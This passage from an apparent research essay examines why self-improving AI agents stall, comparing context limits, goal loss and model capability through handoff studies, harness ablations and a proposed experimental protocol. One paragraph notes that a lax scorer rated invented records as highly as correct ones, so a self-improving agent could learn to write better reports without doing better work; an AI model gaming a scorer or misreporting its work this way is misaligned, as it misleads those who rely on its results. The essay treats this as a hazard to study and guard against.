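One way to tell the explanations apart is to change one thing about a failing agent and see whether it recovers. For example, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study kept revising rejected papers. Giving the question and the reviews to a fresh session would have helped show whether the agents' own history was the cause. Such experiments are harder to interpret than they look, because most changes affect more than one limit.

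### Sorting failures by their remedy

Using a long context and keeping to a goal are partly skills that a model learns in training, so a failure at either is in one sense a failure of capability. A dispute over whether such a failure is "practical" or a matter of "capability" can therefore be only about wording.

A more useful question is whether fixing the failure would require changing the harness, the weights or the computing budget. An agent built around a frozen model can rewrite its harness, and it can use more computation if someone pays for it. But if only new weights would fix a failure, the agent can't fix it alone, whatever the cause.

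When a failure has several remedies, it makes more sense to compare how much each one helps and what it requires than to assign the failure to one limit. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish early disappeared when the harness reset the session, and it was also largely gone in the next model. Similarly, dropping old turns reduces self-conditioning, but so does training a model to reason before it answers, which changes both the weights and the amount of computation.

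Separating the remedies can take an extra experiment. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed beyond about six, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. R1 was trained differently and also writes far more before answering, so this comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. But ordinary models also improved a lot when prompted to write out their working, so extra computation helps even when the weights stay the same.

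A harness change can also make up for weak reasoning. If a delivery agent can't plan routes, for example, a programmer can add a route planner to its harness. A change should count as better context handling only if it keeps, finds or rearranges information that was already available. If the agent writes the route planner itself, the frozen model could evidently solve the problem by writing a program.

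### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each intervention should do to an agent's performance if a single limit is holding it back.

| Intervention | Context size | Use of context | Goal loss | Raw capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger window | Large gain | No gain, or a loss | Gain only if the goal had been cut | No change |
| Irrelevant padding that still fits | No change | Loss | Loss if distance weakens the goal | No change |
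| A correct plan supplied | Small gain | Some gain | Gain if the plan lists every duty | Large gain if planning is the weak step |
| A fresh session from perfect saved state | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain | No change |
| Errors planted in the history (removing them should do the reverse) | No change | Loss | Loss if the errors depart from the goal | No change |
| The goal restated | Gain only if the goal had been cut | Some gain | Large gain | No change |
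| A stronger model taking over midway | No change if the information is gone | Gain if it uses context better | Gain if it resists inherited drift | Large gain |

Each intervention has a confounder, meaning something else that changes at the same time and could explain the result.

With a larger window, the agent keeps more information but also reads more clutter, and the benefit and harm can cancel out. A third group of runs could keep the prompt short and let the agent search the full record. If these runs do better than those with the larger window, the clutter was hurting performance.

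The result of a padding test depends on what the padding contains. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked small open models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time when the padding was up to 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the same amount of padding consisted of other statements about secret codes. In shorter texts, where Liu could separate the causes, most of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the river.

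This test is partly unfair because nothing in the text marks which of the river's codes is correct. An agent's history also contains outdated values, but the order of the values usually shows which one is current.

Liu also tested the masking method that Du and colleagues used to hide padding from the model. At 32,000 tokens, masked padding lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same padding left visible didn't lower it at all. Masking leaves long gaps between the positions of the visible tokens, which models don't encounter in training. Liu's result therefore weakens Du and colleagues' evidence that distance alone harms a model in ordinary use.

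Padding with blank space can also lower scores. On exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of spaces. A padding test for agents should therefore compare neutral text with text that resembles the agent's own history, such as old versions of the file it is editing. If both kinds of text hurt performance, that would point to length. If only the text resembling the agent's history did, that would point to competition between similar passages. Liu's retrieval models had at most 3 billion parameters, so these effects may be much larger or smaller in leading models.

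An agent given a correct plan doesn't have to search for one, so its history also contains less clutter. To control for this, some runs could include both the plan and the records of a failed search. A plan can also give away the answer, for instance if its first step is to check how the program handles leap years. Failure is easier to interpret than success, because an agent that still fails with a correct plan must have some problem other than planning.

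A perfect saved state can likewise contain reasoning that the agent was unable to do. *Do Not Restart* (2026) describes a request to pay an invoice and send the receipt. An agent that takes over halfway needs to know that the payment went through, so that it doesn't pay twice, and that the receipt hasn't been sent. These are facts about the run. But a summary of a debugging session might contain its writer's diagnosis, for example that the fault is in the date code and that the cache can be ruled out.

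An experiment could replace a failing agent's history with one of two kinds of saved state. In one, a program lists the changed files, commands, test results and unfinished requests. In the other, an expert writes a summary with conclusions. If the agent recovers with the program's list, its old history was probably the problem. If it recovers only with the expert's summary, it probably lacked the reasoning to reach those conclusions itself.

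Removing errors from a history also removes the evidence of what didn't work. If errors are planted instead, the model might never have made them itself. In the 16-step version of Menon and colleagues' trading experiment, all the newer models except Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning switched goals properly in their own runs, but only two were fully reliable when they continued a prepared history. A prepared history can therefore show that a weakness exists without showing how often it affects the model's own runs.

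A restated goal is often clearer or more specific than the original, so it can give the agent new information as well as a reminder. The experimenter should therefore repeat the original wording exactly.

If results improve after a stronger model takes over from a weaker one, the gain could come from better reasoning or better use of context, because the stronger model is probably better at both. It also inherits the first model's work, and two recent studies show how much that affects the results.

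### What a stronger model inherits

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model start the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a stronger one take over. Claude Haiku 4.5 handed over to Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol. The researchers tested seven takeover points. On tasks of similar difficulty, about 5% of the weaker model's solo runs would have finished by the earliest point and about half by the latest. The stronger model always kept the edited files, but the researchers varied what it saw of the weaker model's history. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the seven points and counting only tasks that were handed over.

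| Condition | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| Takeover with full history | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Takeover with a summary by the weaker model | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Takeover with a summary by the stronger model | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| Takeover with files only | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 |

With the full history, the stronger model recovered less than half of the gap between the two models. It could read everything the weaker model had done, so missing information can't explain the shortfall. Sol scored 12 points higher when it saw only the files, so most of its shortfall came from the history. For the Claude pair, removing the history raised the score by only 3 points, and the stronger model was still 7 points below its score when working alone. Bad edits left in the files could explain some of that gap.

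The researchers also reversed the order, so that the weaker model took over from the stronger one. Removing the history then lowered the score, from 65.6% to 60.9% for the Claude pair and from 81.0% to 75.4% for the GPT pair. If long histories were harmful only because of their length, removing them should have helped in both directions. The content of the history and which model reads it must therefore matter too.

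*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that takes over a task from another does better with the earlier model's history in its prompt or in a log file it can search. Working alone, Kimi K3 solved 73.5% of 113 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. When it took over from the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B after 30% of that model's usual run, it solved 47.8% with the history in the prompt and 62.0% with the log. When it took over after 75% of the run, it solved 37.2% with the prompt and 50.4% with the log.

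When GPT-5.6 Sol took over at 30% with the history in its prompt, it solved 73.5%, compared with 68.1% alone. When it took over at 75%, it solved 58.4% with the history in its prompt and 67.3% with the log. A later takeover brings more bad edits as well as a longer history, so the timing of the loss doesn't show which one caused it. The difference between the prompt and log results is better evidence of the cause, because the files are the same in both.

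Neither study shows whether the model or the history was the limit, because each leaves out a condition. Ganz and colleagues tested the weaker model, Luna, with its history, and the stronger model with and without that history, but they did not restart Luna from its own files. If Luna had also gained 12 points from a fresh start, clearing the history would be useful with either model. If Luna had gained nothing, only the stronger model could benefit from clearing it.

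### When two changes depend on each other

An invented example shows why all four combinations are needed. The table gives an agent's success rate.

| | Poor context handling | Better context handling |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 35% |
| Stronger model | 40% | 80% |

Better context handling adds 15 points with the weaker model and 40 with the stronger one. The stronger model adds 20 points with poor context handling and 45 with better handling. Of the 60 points gained from both changes, a team would credit context handling with 15 if it made that change first and 40 if it changed the model first. Averaging over the two orders gives 27.5 points for context handling and 32.5 for the model.

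The two changes add 15 and 20 points when made separately but 60 when made together, so 25 points come from their interaction. Averaging splits those 25 points evenly between the two changes, which hides the interaction. It also hides which limit matters more at each stage. At the start, the model limits the agent slightly more than context handling does. Once the agent has the stronger model, better context handling would double its success rate.

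Better context handling and a stronger model can interact even if neither makes the other more effective. If a run succeeds only when it avoids both context errors and reasoning errors, and the two kinds of error are independent, the improvements multiply. Better context handling alone raises the success rate from 20% to 35%, a factor of 1.75, and the stronger model alone doubles it to 40%. Together they would give 20% × 1.75 × 2 = 70%, an interaction of 15 points over the 55% expected from adding the two gains. Only the remaining 10 points of the interaction suggest that the stronger model makes better use of the improved context.

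Those 10 points could easily be chance in a small experiment. With 100 different tasks in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the interaction is about 9 points. Using the same tasks in all four conditions would usually reduce that error, but measuring the interaction still needs far more runs than comparing two harnesses.

### Taking a harness apart

Testing the parts of a harness separately can show which ones help. Jung and Son (2026) did this in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* for an agent that plays a version of Battleship. The agent has 40 shots to sink hidden ships and can ask 15 questions, and some of the information it gets is wrong. Jung and Son added one part at a time and played 54 games with each version.

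| Harness | Games won |
|---|---|
| Estimates where the ships are and fires at the likeliest square | 27 (50.0%) |
| Also plans its shots and questions | 40 (74.1%) |
| Also has rules for revising its strategy, switched off | 31 (57.4%) |
| The same rules, switched on | 30 (55.6%) |
| Also lets a language model make some revisions | 29 (53.7%) |

Planning gave the largest gain, and it used no language model. Jung and Son say the 95% intervals for the first two versions don't overlap, but they do slightly (37.1% to 62.9% and 61.1% to 83.9%). A difference of 13 games is still unlikely to be due to chance. This gain comes from the harness, but through better reasoning about what to do next, much as with the route planner.

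Wins fell from 40 to 31 while the new rules were switched off. Installing the rules had also cut the agent's questions from 12 per game to about 8, so adding one part changed another even in a harness built for this purpose.

The language model acted on only 4.3% of turns and made almost no difference. Jung and Son conclude that its role in this harness is small, but they used a small Gemma model and added it last, when other parts of the harness already handled most of the task. GPT-5-mini won 77.8% of games without any of these parts. A model's contribution therefore depends on the model and on what the harness already does.

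Removing parts one at a time from a finished harness has a similar problem. If output truncation and compaction each prevent context overflow, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both would end many runs. With three parts, testing all eight combinations avoids this mistake.

Another approach is to move decisions from the harness to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which an agent downloads trade records page by page from an unreliable service, removes duplicates and submits the result. Ordinary code did nearly all of this in the original harness, but the model had to do everything itself in the reduced one.

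The original harness hid large differences between the models. Seven models submitted identical files and scored a perfect 1 for accuracy with it. With the reduced harness, four of them still scored 1, but GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.

A score of zero doesn't show which decision went wrong. In a larger set of runs, Llama submitted an empty file, although it had collected about 83% of the records when the harness handled the mechanical work. GPT-4o's failures were more specific. In 30 further runs, it succeeded in all 14 where it changed a faulty request for page 0 and failed in the other 16. Moving one decision at a time would help find such weaknesses, but only if the model's choices vary. When the researchers left models only the choice between retrying and skipping after a fault, the models never skipped in 120 runs, so the test couldn't measure the effect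 of that choice.

The scoring program can hide differences as well. The benchmark's original scorer gave the same score, 0.987, to a correct set of records and an invented one, because it checked the format and the agent's own report instead of the data. A self-improving agent that kept edits based on such a score could learn to write better reports without doing better work.

### Running one task at several lengths

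METR's data don't show whether agents fail on long tasks because errors build up or because long tasks contain harder work. Zhao suggests running nested portions of the same task many times, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole.

Suppose 80 of 100 runs complete the first half of a task correctly, and 40 of another 100 complete all of it. The success rate is then about 80% for the first half and, among runs that get through it, about 50% for the second (40 out of 80). The second half is therefore riskier, but these results don't show why.

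Suppose we then start 100 fresh sessions at the halfway point, with correct files and a plain record of what exists. If about 80 succeed, the second half is no harder than the first, and something the agents carried over from the first half was causing the extra failures. If about 50 succeed, the extra failures occurred because the second half is harder for this agent. A figure in between would suggest both causes.

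Zhao also proposes adding planted errors. The experimenter puts a mistake into the work at the halfway point and records whether the agent repairs it, which measures recovery, and whether it makes more new mistakes afterwards, which measures self-conditioning.

The main difficulty is that an agent asked for half a project may plan differently from one asked for all of it. Every agent should therefore get the full request, and the experimenter should check its work at the halfway point without telling the agent beforehand. This only works for projects that can be tested halfway through, and many real ones can't.

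### A protocol for a self-improvement loop

One way to find out what stops a self-improving agent is to let it improve until it stalls and then relax one limit at a time. The following proposed design combines the controls above.

Start five separate loops with the same frozen model and a competent harness, since a deliberately poor one would exaggerate the gains from better context handling. In each round, the agent attempts practice tasks and edits its harness, and the system tests the edits on validation tasks. A loop has stalled when its validation score hasn't risen for three rounds. Then make eight copies of each stalled loop, covering every combination of three changes, and run them for five more rounds:

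- **Context.** Engineers add a component that keeps the prompt short and lets the agent search the full record of its run. The agent can't edit this component.
- **Goal.** The harness repeats the original request word for word every 20 steps, both during tasks and during editing. The other copies get neutral text of the same length.
- **Model.** A stronger model from the same family replaces the frozen one.

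The copy with none of these changes is the control. If it starts improving again, the loop hadn't really stalled.

All copies should have the same tasks, tools, time limits, token budgets, number of edits per round and rule for accepting edits. A stronger model usually costs more per token, so the researchers should also compare results at equal cost. Before the experiment, they should test whether the scorer can tell correct, empty and invented answers apart. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues preregistered a prediction about how stress affects agents. The prediction held for GPT-5 under the original scorer, but the effect disappeared when they compared the same submissions with the correct data.

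The main result is the score on held-out tasks, which play no part in accepting edits. Some should resemble the practice tasks and others should come from different kinds of work. Each final harness should attempt every held-out task at least three times. The margin of error has to be based on the differences between the five loops, because all the scores from one loop depend on the same harness. Loops can also turn out differently by luck. In Xu's experiment, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a harmful form of compaction in one of three attempts.

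The researchers should also give a random sample of failed steps to the original frozen model, each in a short prompt with all the facts it needs. Where possible, a program should collect these facts, so that nobody adds a diagnosis of the failure to the prompt. People who don't know which copy a run came from should count how often the agent violated or abandoned the original request.

| Explanation | Results that would count against it |
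|---|---|
| Context size | Runs no longer lose information, but the held-out score doesn't rise |
| Use of context | The model fails the sampled steps just as often in a short, clean prompt |
| Goal loss | Failed runs rarely depart from the request, and repeating it helps no more than neutral text |
| Raw capability | The stronger model does no better, and the frozen model solves most of the sampled steps in a clean prompt |

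If the context change helps, the next test would compare a larger context window with a short prompt containing the same information, to separate the effect of window size from how well the agent uses its context. If agents still depart from the request when it is repeated, they may be copying their own history, which a fresh session would test. If the stronger model helps, using it only as the editor and then only as the solver would show whether it writes better edits or uses the harness better.

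If none of the eight copies improves, the researchers should try new practice tasks with a more reliable scorer before concluding that the agent has reached its limit.
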